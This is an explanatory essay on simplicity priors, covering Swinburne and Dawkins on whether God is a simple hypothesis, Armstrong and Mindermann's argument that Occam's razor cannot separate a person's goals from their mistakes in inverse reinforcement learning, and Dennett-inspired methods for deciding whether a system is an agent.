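The philosopher Richard Swinburne argues that God is the simplest explanation of the universe. In *Bayes, God, and the Multiverse*, Swinburne (2012) treats simplicity as the main source of a hypothesis's probability before any evidence. In his account, a simple hypothesis postulates few things, kinds of thing, properties and laws. The properties it postulates are readily observable, and its mathematics is simple. Because infinitely many theories fit any body of evidence equally well, he holds that without an objective standard of simplicity there would be no objective fact about what the evidence supports.

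In *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, Swinburne (2011) replies to his critic Jeremy Gwiazda that simplicity largely determines the prior probability only of hypotheses that explain something. This is narrower in scope than the universal prior, which assigns a probability to every string.

Swinburne's *God as the Simplest Explanation of the Universe* (2010) argues that God has a single essential property, everlasting omnipotence. God is also perfectly free, but Swinburne counts this as the absence of a property because it means having no irrational desires. The other attributes follow from these two. A being who can do anything must know all necessary truths and everything about the past. Necessary truths include moral ones, so God knows what is good, and he does it because he has no irrational desire to do otherwise. God cannot know in advance what he will freely choose, so Swinburne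 excludes this from omniscience.

Swinburne prefers unlimited power to limited power for the same reason he would prefer a particle of zero mass to one with a mass of 0.34127 units. In a passage quoted by Internet Infidels, a website critical of religion, he writes that a finite limit "cries out for an explanation", while zero and infinity have a neatness that other numbers lack. Zero power would not serve his argument, because something with no powers would not be a person.

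Swinburne's scientific precedent is Newton's theory of gravity, in which even the tiniest particle attracts every other particle in the universe. He thinks the theory was probable in 1689 because such a sweeping power is so simple. Miller (2015), in *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, likewise defends God's unlimited properties by pointing to scientists' preference for universal laws. A physical first cause does worse by Swinburne's standards because a single particle would need a definite mass and charge, and a location if anything else existed.

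His treatment of fine-tuning, the observation that the constants of physics lie within the narrow limits that allow life, shows how much his argument depends on simplicity. He estimates the probability that God would create humans at about one half, and he is willing to grant that the combined physical theories of a single universe predict the fine-tuning with probability one. The evidence then favours physics by one bit, yet he concludes that theism is far more probable, because he gives it a much higher prior for its simplicity.

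### Words that come free

The biologist Richard Dawkins finds this absurd. In *Why There Almost Certainly Is No God* (2006), he argues that a designer must be at least as improbable as whatever it explains. In his view, intelligent beings appear late in the universe, after a long process of evolution, so an intelligence cannot have come first.

In an essay quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023), Dawkins measures complexity by the smallest number of words, or more strictly bits, needed to describe a thing. A centipede is simpler than a lobster because a book on its anatomy can describe one middle segment and then add "repeat", while most of a lobster's segments differ. The centipede is simpler in almost any language, because both books need the same vocabulary of legs and segments, and a language that lacks those words lengthens both by about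 the same amount. God and a physical law have no such shared vocabulary, so a change of language can affect the length of one description far more than the other.

Belief is the clearest case. Swinburne holds that having a belief is "too primitive to be defined", and he compares God's knowledge to what someone takes in when looking at a scene, which is a single state rather than a list of sentences. A primitive in a description language is a term that needs no further definition. The brain machine has beliefs and purposes as primitives, and Python doesn't. If we grant Swinburne his primitives, "a person who believes every truth" is a short description. Dawkins assumes that the description must also include how believing works. The two could therefore agree on every step of the reasoning and still disagree by millions of bits about the length of the description.

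Counting properties has the same weakness. Any bundle of properties can have a single name, as "Fnord!" showed, and "omnipotence" might be such a name. *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* (Langtry, 2011) quotes a partial defence from Swinburne, that one formulation of a law is less simple than another if its terms must be defined using the other's terms, but the other's terms can be understood without it. This rules out "Fnord!" but gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", because "grue" can be defined using "green" and "blue", and "green" can be defined using "grue" and "bleen".

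Here the preference for readily observable properties can break the tie. Anyone with normal sight can see that a leaf is green, but to know whether it is grue they must also know whether somebody had already observed it. Because Swinburne's standard depends on what humans find easy to observe, it builds part of a human being into the description language, though much less than Habryka's machine does. The standard is also awkward for his conclusion, because nobody can observe omnipotence by looking. Langtry goes further and argues that the whole notion of "postulating a property" is deeply problematic, but does not decide whether theism is simple.

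Swinburne says that it is always simpler to postulate an absence than a presence, so he counts perfect freedom, the absence of irrational desires, as adding no complexity. In Python, leaving out the code for irrational desires does make a program shorter. With the human brain as the reference machine, the ordinary word "person" already includes irrational desires, and removing them takes extra words.

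Goodness probably takes the most bits to specify. Swinburne argues that a conscious being needs fewer properties than a lifeless object to produce the same effects, because moral beliefs motivate it. God sees what is good and acts on it. But a program that acts on what is good needs a way to identify it. This may take few bits if moral truths follow from a short principle, and a great many if they don't. Swinburne's language gives God this knowledge along with omnipotence. Without it, the theist could not say why God would make humans rather than an empty universe, and "God did it" would be compatible with any outcome, as "a witch did it" is.

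### Disputes that survive a change of language

Agreeing on a reference machine wouldn't settle the whole quarrel. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins called something complex if its parts are arranged in a way unlikely to arise by chance. Plantinga (2007), in *The Dawkins Confusion*, replies that God is a spirit and has no parts, so God isn't complex by Dawkins's own definition. That is a fair reply to that definition, but it fails against the one based on bits, because a thing without parts can have a long description. A single point particle whose mass takes a million patternless digits to specify has no parts and a complexity of over three million bits. Dawkins (2023), in *Whatever “Divine Simplicity” means to Theologians*, insists that Swinburne himself uses "simplicity" in the scientific sense, so the definition in bits is the relevant one for this dispute.

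But some of Dawkins's objections lose their force under that definition. He complains that God would need the bandwidth to read the thoughts of seven billion people at once, but program length doesn't measure bandwidth. In any ordinary language, a program that produces a world and a complete copy of it is only slightly longer than one that produces the world alone. If a perfect copy counts as knowledge, knowing everybody's thoughts adds few bits to the description of a world that already contains them. Knowing only some people's thoughts would take more bits, because the program must specify whose.

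His claim that a designer must be at least as complex as the design is close to a theorem. A program that prints a design and stops is a description of that design, so it cannot be shorter than the design's shortest description. But the theorem applies to any cause, including the laws of physics. Physics can have a short description and still lead to complex animals because chance supplies many of the details, and a creator who chose freely among equally good options could supply details in the same way. Changing the reference machine wouldn't make the theorem favour either side.

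Gwiazda objects to Swinburne's use of infinity because physicists who find an infinite density at the centre of a black hole or at the Big Bang usually conclude that their theory has gone wrong (as summarised by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, 2010). Gwiazda adds that if zero is as neat as infinity, a God with no power, knowledge or freedom should be as simple as one with unlimited amounts. Swinburne can answer that such a being wouldn't be a person and would explain nothing. That is a reason to ignore the powerless God, but it doesn't make that God less simple.

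The dispute about infinity involves only a small number of bits. Leaving out a limit is usually shorter than stating it, but an arbitrary forty-digit limit takes only about 133 bits, and a round one such as 10^40 takes far fewer. Swinburne also compares an unlimited God with only one limited God at a time. There are 10^40 possible limits of up to forty digits, and each may be very improbable while together they have a considerable share of the probability. In the same way, each possible human brain is improbable, but the existence of some human brain need not be. Preferring infinity to any given finite number is therefore no reason to think that God, if there is one, has no limits.

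Swinburne's God knows all necessary truths, which would ordinarily include every truth of arithmetic. No program on any reference machine can list all the truths of arithmetic without including a falsehood, since such a program could be used to determine whether any other program stops. English can describe this knowledge in five words, "knows every truth of arithmetic", because it can define things that no procedure can produce. Switching from Python to the brain machine doesn't help, because the person with the notebook can't list all the truths of arithmetic either. A theist could answer that a hypothesis only has to predict what people observe, which might take very little of God's knowledge, but the program would then describe God's effects and leave out most of God.

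Plantinga also gives an argument that doesn't depend on description length. In classical theology God is a necessary being, who exists in every possible world, so the probability that God exists is 1. This doesn't settle the matter, because someone can reasonably be unsure whether there is a necessary being, just as a mathematician can be unsure of an unproved theorem that, if true, is necessarily true. Plantinga makes a stronger point when he says that Dawkins may not assume materialism to show that God is improbable. If a mind has to be an arrangement of particles, then a mind that came before all particles is impossible, whatever its description length.

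Plantinga also asks us to imagine explorers who find tractors on a distant planet. They would be right to infer that intelligent beings built them, even though the builders must be at least as complex as the tractors and nobody has explained where the builders came from. As in the example of the distant fire, the inference relies on experience. The explorers come from a planet where people build tractors, so they already know that such minds exist and what they do. Plantinga wants to explain life on Earth by God in the same way, but nobody has watched gods make living things on other planets.

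## Inferring what a person wants from how they act

A full explanation of why a person did something covers both what they wanted and how well they went about getting it. The same action can fit more than one combination of the two. For example, a tourist who leaves a waiter one small coin may be stingy, or may be generous but confused about the currency.

Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to recover an agent's goals from its behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the agent picks the best available action, perhaps with random slips. But many human mistakes aren't random. People repeatedly put off unpleasant tasks, and a program that treats this as roughly optimal will conclude that they want the tasks left undone. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a program could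 not solve this problem by inferring goals and mistakes together and using a simplicity prior to choose between explanations, however much behaviour it observed.

In their model, a person moves between states and picks one of a finite set of actions in each, following a policy π. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of state and action. The planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A planner–reward pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. In the model, the observer already knows π completely, so further watching can't change the odds between compatible pairs.

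Suppose Anna has resolved to get fit. There are two states, weekday and weekend, and two actions, run and rest. She runs on weekdays and rests at weekends. Her friends say that she wants to run every day but gets lazy at weekends. In their account, her reward function gives 1 for running and 0 for resting in both states. Her planner picks the action with the higher reward on weekdays, and picks rest at weekends whatever the reward. This planner and reward function are called the intended pair because they match human judgement.

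### Any reward fits any policy

Let π be any policy and R any reward function, and let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function.

If each reward can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible reward functions for Anna. A planner assigns one of four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) planners. For any given reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners return Anna's policy. Someone who starts by treating all pairs of planner and reward function as equally likely will therefore still consider all 16 reward functions equally likely after learning everything about Anna's behaviour.

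Acting on the wrong reward function can lead to large regret, which is the difference between the most reward any policy could earn and the reward the chosen policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever a helper does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible. To see why, suppose that under R the best policy earns b, the worst earns w and the helper earns v. The helper's regret is b − v under R and v − w under the negated reward function, −R. These add up to b − w, the largest regret possible under either function, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

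Results of this kind usually no longer apply under a prior that favours simple hypotheses, so the obvious remedy is to prefer the planner–reward pair with the shortest description.

### Three degenerate pairs

Three pairs of a planner and a reward function are easy to build from any policy π, but none is useful for working out what the person wants. The first combines the indifferent planner, p_π, which returns π whatever the reward, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. The second combines the greedy planner, p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for the action π prescribes and 0 for any other. The third negates both parts of the second. For any planner p, −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p_g picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

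| Pair | What the planner returns | Weekday reward: run, rest | Weekend reward: run, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | The better-rewarded action on weekdays; rest at weekends | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Indifferent | Run on weekdays, rest at weekends | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Greedy | The better-rewarded action | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Double negation | The worse-rewarded action | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |

All four pairs produce Anna's policy, but a machine that tried to maximise her reward would treat her differently in each case. With the intended pair, it would get her out of bed on Saturdays. With the indifferent pair, it would have no reason to do anything for her. With the greedy pair, it would make sure nobody disturbed her weekends, and with the double negation it would have her rest on weekdays and run at weekends.

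We can also negate the intended pair. In that case, Anna hates running, and on weekdays she reliably does what she likes least. A machine that accepted this explanation would stop her from running at all.

### Why the degenerate pairs have short descriptions

Armstrong and Mindermann build these pairs from six basic operations:

1. f₁(p) = (p, 0) attaches the zero reward to a planner.
2. f₂(R) = (p_g, R) attaches the greedy planner to a reward function.
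3. f₃(p, R) = p(R) runs a planner on a reward function to get a policy.
4. f₄(p, R) = (−p, −R) negates both parts of a pair.
5. f₅(π) = p_π turns a policy into the indifferent planner for it.
6. f₆(π) = R_π turns a policy into the reward for obeying it.

Combining these functions gives four operations on planner-reward pairs. F₁ runs a pair to get its policy, turns the policy into an indifferent planner and attaches the zero reward. F₂ runs the pair, turns the policy into the reward for obeying it and attaches the greedy planner. F₃ does the same as F₂ and then negates both parts. F₄ is f₄.

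All of these are short programs in an ordinary programming language. Finding the best-rewarded action, for example, takes only a loop and a comparison. To say how short they must be, Armstrong and Mindermann define the F-complexity of a language L as the most that any of the four operations can add to the description length of any pair:

F-complexity of L = max [K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R)], over all pairs (p, R) and i = 1, 2, 3, 4

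A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c bits, and reasonable if c is a number that seems intuitively low.

Two results follow almost immediately. Let (p, R) be the shortest pair compatible with π. F₁ turns it into the indifferent pair, so in a c-reasonable language

K_L(p_π, 0) ≤ K_L(p, R) + c.

F₂ and F₃ give the same bound for the other two degenerate pairs. All three are therefore within c bits of the shortest description any compatible pair could have (Proposition 7). F₄ shows that (−p, −R) is at most c bits longer than (p, R). Negating twice restores the original pair, so the bound also holds in reverse, and the two lengths differ by at most c bits (Proposition 8).

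The restriction to reasonable languages is necessary. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a language in which the string "0" encodes the intended pair and every other pair has an extremely long code. Occam's razor picks the intended pair in that language, but the language isn't c-reasonable for any small c, since F₁ maps a pair with a one-bit code to a pair with an extremely long one.

In a less extreme version, we add the intended pair to Python's standard library under a very short name. Any program can then call the pair, run it to get Anna's policy and wrap the result in an indifferent planner, so the degenerate pairs become short too. If the language must be c-reasonable, the intended pair can never be more than c bits shorter than the degenerate pairs.

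But c bits can matter a great deal. With c = 20, a simplicity prior could still make the intended pair a million times as probable as each degenerate one. In NIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one referee warned that a similar constant in an earlier draft might be large and asked for an upper bound.

The same applies to the negated pair. If the two minus signs add a byte each, the version without them is 2^16, or about 65,000, times as probable. But this advantage depends on a convention. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost function instead of maximising a reward. In a language with "minimise" as a primitive and no word for "maximise", the reward-seeking planner needs the extra minus sign.

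### The claim that the intended pair is longer

Propositions 7 and 8 would be harmless if the intended pair were the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is considerably longer than the degenerate pairs, and they give three informal arguments for this.

The first is that human irrationality takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. A planner that includes anchoring must specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, including whether it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair therefore determines a bias function, which measures how far the person falls short of their goals in each state. Anna's is 0 on weekdays and 1 at weekends. The function is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the indifferent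 and greedy pairs make her perfectly rational and the double negation makes her lose one point at every step.

Their second argument is that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about preferences between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition of Anna's behaviour would thus contain information about whoever made it that is not in her policy.

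People have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour. Economists have one explicit proposal, revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. It assumes that people choose rationally, so it can't identify their mistakes.

An earlier draft stated the conjecture as a formal assumption that the bias function remains complex even for someone who knows the policy. The NIPS referee at first called this a strong assumption that the draft didn't justify, but later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score.

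### Kokotajlo's reply

In 2019 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the paper's reasoning would equally show that Occam's razor can't identify the laws of physics. Suppose laws D and initial conditions C together produce the whole history of the universe, E, so that D(C) = E. We can build degenerate pairs here too. In one, the initial conditions are empty and the law is "E happens", and in another, the initial conditions are E itself and the laws do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest way to generate E. Yet most people think Occam's razor helps physicists find the right laws.

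He then proposed that the intended pair is the shortest way to generate the person's policy π, and called this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Propositions 7 and 8 are consistent with it. The degenerate pairs need some description of π, and if the shortest one runs the intended planner on the intended reward, they must contain the intended pair and be a few bits longer.

Kokotajlo argued that the three arguments for the conjecture don't refute this hypothesis. The intended pair may be very complex, but the policy is too, and only the difference in their complexity matters. People have failed to find a simple account of human motives, but physicists haven't finished their work either. One description can contain more information than another without being longer. For example, "twenty nines" is shorter than the number it stands for, even though it also contains information about English spelling.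 Every program that generates a policy, including the shortest, contains details that the policy leaves open.

Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. One file unpacks into a picture, which represents the policy. A second file unpacks into the same picture plus another complicated one, which represents the bias function. The second file must be larger unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, because on his hypothesis the bias function *is* easy to derive from the policy.

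A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity identifies exactly what they disagree about. Up to a small error term,

K(policy and bias function) = K(policy) + the bits needed to get the bias function from the policy's shortest program.

The conjecture holds if the last term is large. None of the three arguments shows how large it is, so Kokotajlo is right that they don't establish the conjecture. Armstrong's best evidence is that nobody has found a short way to derive one from the other, but a short derivation may exist and be hard to find.

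Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave what seems a better reason to doubt the hypothesis. He would expect physical laws to give good answers about untested cases because physics follows simple rules that stay the same when the starting conditions change. But he would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour. If Shah is right, the shortest program for Anna's policy might describe neurons, hormones and her upbringing, with no part that corresponds to her goals. Somebody would still have to decide which parts count as wants and which as weaknesses. Kokotajlo himself suspects that this is so, and he objected more to the paper's arguments than to its conclusion.

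Shah also accepted that the degenerate laws are a problem for physics, but only for some purposes. Any pair that generates E will predict E. The problem arises with counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched a missile if the launch codes had been posted online. If the law is "E happens", changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so the answer is always no. Similarly, the indifferent planner implies that Anna would keep running if she stopped caring about her health.

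Physicists can often check such answers because they can observe and vary the starting conditions, for example by dropping a ball from one metre and then from two. But nobody can observe or set Anna's reward function, and her policy shows only what her planner does with one reward function. Pooling many people's policies doesn't remove the difficulty, because a short loop can apply F₁ to all of them.

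Choosing between theories that make the same predictions also matters more in practice for wants than for physics. In the essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory without making a mistake. But two theories of Anna's wants that predict the same behaviour would lead a machine to do different things for her. A commenter on the essay argues that someone who tried heroin would probably go on to behave as if they wanted it, so a machine might infer that everybody wants heroin and that not taking it is a mistake.

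### Theory of mind as a description language

Anna's friends manage this complex decomposition without effort. Armstrong explains this by saying that people have a theory of mind, a partly inborn and partly learned ability to read goals and mistakes into behaviour. The decomposition is simple for anyone with this ability, but a program without it needs a very long description, as it did for Thor's anger.

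We can put a limit on the difference. Let T be the shortest program that takes a policy and returns the pair that people would consider right. Then

K(intended pair) ≤ K(π) + |T| + a constant.

The complexity of the intended pair therefore can't exceed that of the degenerate pairs by much more than the length of T. In Python, T might take millions of bits. When the reference machine is a human brain, as in Habryka's proposal, an English phrase such as "what she really wants" specifies most of T.

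Even with a brain as the description language, counting symbols alone doesn't guarantee the right answer. The sentence "She wants to run but is lazy at weekends." has 41 characters, while "She wants nothing and runs on weekdays." has 39. At eight bits per character, the second is about 65,000 times as probable as the first, though anyone who knew Anna would think it absurd. Human vocabulary makes both the intended pair and the indifferent pair short to describe.

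People reject the second sentence because they have expectations about what humans want, as well as words for describing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call such expectations normative assumptions and argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about each other's motives. A prior that included these assumptions would have to lower the probability that a person wants nothing, however few bits that description takes.

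Adding a few constraints by hand may not be enough. In the discussion under Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a commenter argued that some reward functions are easy to reject. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, so he was presumably not trying to do the opposite of what he wanted. Armstrong agreed that a bit or two of information would exclude the standard degenerate planner-reward pairs, but replied that many other wrong pairs are also simpler than the intended one, and that excluding them one by one would amount to writing out the intended reward by hand. The commenter wasn't convinced that it would take so much, and neither had a worked-out list of constraints to test.

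### Penalising running time

A different remedy is to change what counts as simple. Schmidhuber's speed prior gives less probability to programs that take a long time to run. One way to combine length and time, which goes back to Leonid Levin, is

Kt = program length + log₂(running time).

Another measure, KT, adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm.

This might help, because the greedy planner has to check every possible action to find the one with the highest reward for obeying π, and each check runs π again. With a thousand actions, the planner takes about a thousand times as long as π alone. This adds only about ten bits under Kt, but the penalty under KT could be very large.

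Armstrong and Mindermann show that the penalty can be avoided. If the planner receives the reward function as source code, it can first check whether the code has the form "run this policy and give 1 if the action matches". If so, it runs the policy once and returns the result. The indifferent pair doesn't need this trick, because it doesn't use the reward and takes about as long to run as π.

Kokotajlo had another reason for preferring a speed prior. The shortest program for somebody's policy might simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants eventually simulate ours and write that policy in huge flaming letters. The program would only have to run until the letters appeared and then read them, but this would take an extremely long time, so a speed prior would give it very little weight. He thought the intended pair might then be the best way to generate the policy, though he wasn't sure.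 Shah said he felt little better about the speed prior than about the ordinary one.

A speed prior probably gives more sensible descriptions of the policy. But F₁ adds almost nothing to the running time of whichever description the prior favors, so the indifferent pair still ranks almost as high. The prior might even count against the intended pair, since looking up a habit is usually faster than working out an action from a goal.

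The paper also considers limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward. This fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy one in the rest could still meet that requirement.

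### Looking inside the head

The policy leaves out how a person reaches a decision, and knowing how might provide the missing evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other in this situation.

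If we could read Alice's program and found that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. A program that estimated the chance from Bob's behaviour and called when it was *below* one half would suggest the other motive. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and neurons have no labels to show what they represent.

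Sometimes we can't infer what an agent wants even when we have its complete program and understand it well. Armstrong describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until somebody presses a switch, and then keeps pressing a second button until somebody presses the switch again. The agent might like the first button, and the switch forces it to act against its wishes. It might like the second, and the switch frees it to press the button it prefers. Or the switch might change what it likes. All three accounts are consistent with complete knowledge of how the agent works.

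### Assumptions that narrow down the reward

Recent researchers mostly accept that some assumption about the planner is necessary, and study how much each one achieves. Even a fully known planner leaves some ambiguity about what the person wants. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods that assume people choose better actions more often, according to a fixed formula. Under this formula, a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability always fits the person's behavior perfectly. If Anna runs on nine weekdays in ten, we can assign ln 0.9 (about −0.11) to running and ln 0.1 (about −2.30) to resting, and the formula will give running a probability of exactly 0.9. This reward is closely related to the reward for obeying the policy.

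When the planner is known, there are ways to resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report that the reward becomes identifiable if researchers know the value of one action in every state. They also cite a proof that watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Neither remedy works with an unknown planner, since the indifferent planner can reproduce what a person does in any number of environments. Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs instead. Tennis players presumably want to win, so one group of economists assumed this and inferred what professional servers believe about their own serves.

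Assuming the wrong planner can be worse than admitting ignorance. If we assume Anna is rational apart from random slips, we will conclude she wants to rest at weekends, and observing more weekends will only make us more confident. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound for experts who differ slightly from the assumed model, and notes that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward goes wrong. They think we cannot build an error-free model of human behaviour, except perhaps in very narrow settings.

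A weaker assumption is that a person falls short of optimal behavior by no more than some limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) takes a declared limit for each of several imperfect demonstrators and keeps every reward function under which they all stay within their limits. If the demonstrators vary enough, this can recover the right set of rewards even when no demonstrator is close to optimal.

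In Anna's case, the limit determines whether the intended reward function is kept. If she really wants to run every day, she loses one point on two days out of seven, or about 0.29 points a day. A limit of 0.3 keeps 12 of the 16 reward functions, including the intended one and the one that is zero everywhere. A limit of 0.2 keeps only nine and excludes the intended one. An observer therefore has to know roughly how irrational Anna is before they can work out what she wants. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward.

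Watching people improve might also help. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out which films they like. If we know only that their average regret shrinks to zero, we can learn which option is best for them but not how much they value the others. We can recover the relative values of all the options if we also assume that the person chooses with a known degree of randomness and that their own estimates become accurate. Neither assumption fits Anna, who already knows what she would prefer and makes the same mistake every weekend.

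Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The training examples pair behaviour with the rewards behind it, so this is in effect an attempt to learn T from labelled examples. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the target. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

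Schwarzer and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the method infers rewards as accurately as the behaviour allows, if new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. Their labels were correct because the rewards came from the simulator, but labels for people would have to come from somebody's judgement.

Asking Anna what she wants does not rule out the degenerate pairs, because talking is also behaviour, and an indifferent planner can produce her answer as easily as it produces the running. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, one commenter suggested that remarks such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" could rule them out. Armstrong answered that such a remark is evidence about her goals only if we first assume that she is telling the truth and knows what she wants.

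## Deciding whether a system is an agent

Everyone who tried to explain Anna's weekends assumed that she has goals. People don't attribute goals to a falling stone, and they disagree about whether it makes sense to attribute them to a thermostat. We can use a simplicity prior to decide by comparing the shortest good description of a system that mentions a goal with the shortest good one that doesn't.

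### The intentional stance

The idea behind this comparison comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

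For Dennett, anything that we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance really does have beliefs. This seems to let in too much, because we could correctly predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we learn nothing new about it by taking the stance, whereas doing so is often the only practical way to guess a chess computer's next move.

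Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would not need the intentional stance. Dennett argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because there are countless ways to move one's fingers and vocal cords when ordering 500 shares, and the market responds to all of them in the same way. He holds that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective".

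Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defines real patterns by description length. A picture of 900 black or white dots contains a pattern if some description of it is shorter than the 900-bit list of dots. He considers a code that names only six pictures, A to F, and objects that a code must be able to name every possible picture, which takes 900 bits in the worst case. This requirement rules out a code that gives every picture a short description. But a fully general code can still give one chosen picture a short description, just as a universal machine can for one chosen object, so his test also needs a choice of language.

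### From stances to probabilities

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the physical and intentional stances into two classes of hypothesis. A device is a rule that maps the history of inputs and outputs directly to the next output. An agent is a goal, written as a utility function, plus a procedure for pursuing it. An observer who sees only a system's behaviour can then calculate the probability that it belongs to each class.

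1. Weight the devices. Each device d gets a prior weight w_d, which is 2^(−ℓ_d) if its shortest program on the reference machine has ℓ_d bits. The device class as a whole gives the observed actions the probability M_d = Σ w_d · d(actions | inputs).
2. Weight the goals. Each goal u gets a weight w_u, which can be equal for all goals on a finite list, or 2^(−ℓ_u).
3. Work out how likely the actions are for an agent with each goal. The observer finds the best action in every situation by planning ahead, and assumes that the agent takes it with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random. The error rate ε is unknown, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four actions, one of which is always best, and the system took the best one b times in T steps, the average is

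   π_u(actions) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, b) × (1/3)^(T − b),

   where C(T, b) is the number of ways to choose b steps out of T. The agent class gives the actions the probability M_g = Σ w_u · π_u(actions).
4. Combine the classes. Each starts with a probability of one half, so P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Under the right goal, a sequence of ten best actions has a probability of 1/11, and a sequence with nine best actions out of ten has a probability of 1/330. Someone guessing at random among four actions would get all ten right about once in a million attempts.

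### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves in four directions around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenters could make it follow any sequence of moves, so the verdicts are about its path, not any mechanism inside it.

The agent class had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell made 24 contexts, and so 4^24 (about 3 × 10^14) deterministic rules. Within each context, the device class gave the first move a probability of 1/4. If the same move was repeated, its probability rose to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on.

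The table converts the published results into bits, where fewer bits mean that the class made the path more probable.

| What the triangle did | As a device (bits) | As an agent (bits) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | Device, by 28.1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | Agent, by 9.9 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 | Agent, by 16.6 |
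| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Device, by 36.7 |
| Changed its target on the way, one goal allowed | 93.0 | 132.9 | Device, by 39.9 |
| The same path, changes of goal allowed | 93.0 | 43.7 | Agent, by 49.3 |
| Made 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 | Device, by 3.6 |

A margin of 9.9 bits means odds of about 940 to 1. For the wall-follower, the paper gives a posterior that corresponds to only 25 bits, but the verdict is the same. The straight path gives a smaller margin than the clumsy one because it is short and "keep going" is also a good device rule. The random path's 92 per cent probability of coming from a device means little, because both classes did slightly worse than pure guessing, which takes 200 bits for 100 moves, and the method doesn't allow the answer "neither".

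### Where the language enters

The two rows for the path with a change of target show how much the verdict depends on what the agent class can express. The triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent had to keep a single goal, the path looked like a device's. Orseau and colleagues then allowed goals to change, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the verdict for the same path moved by 89 bits.

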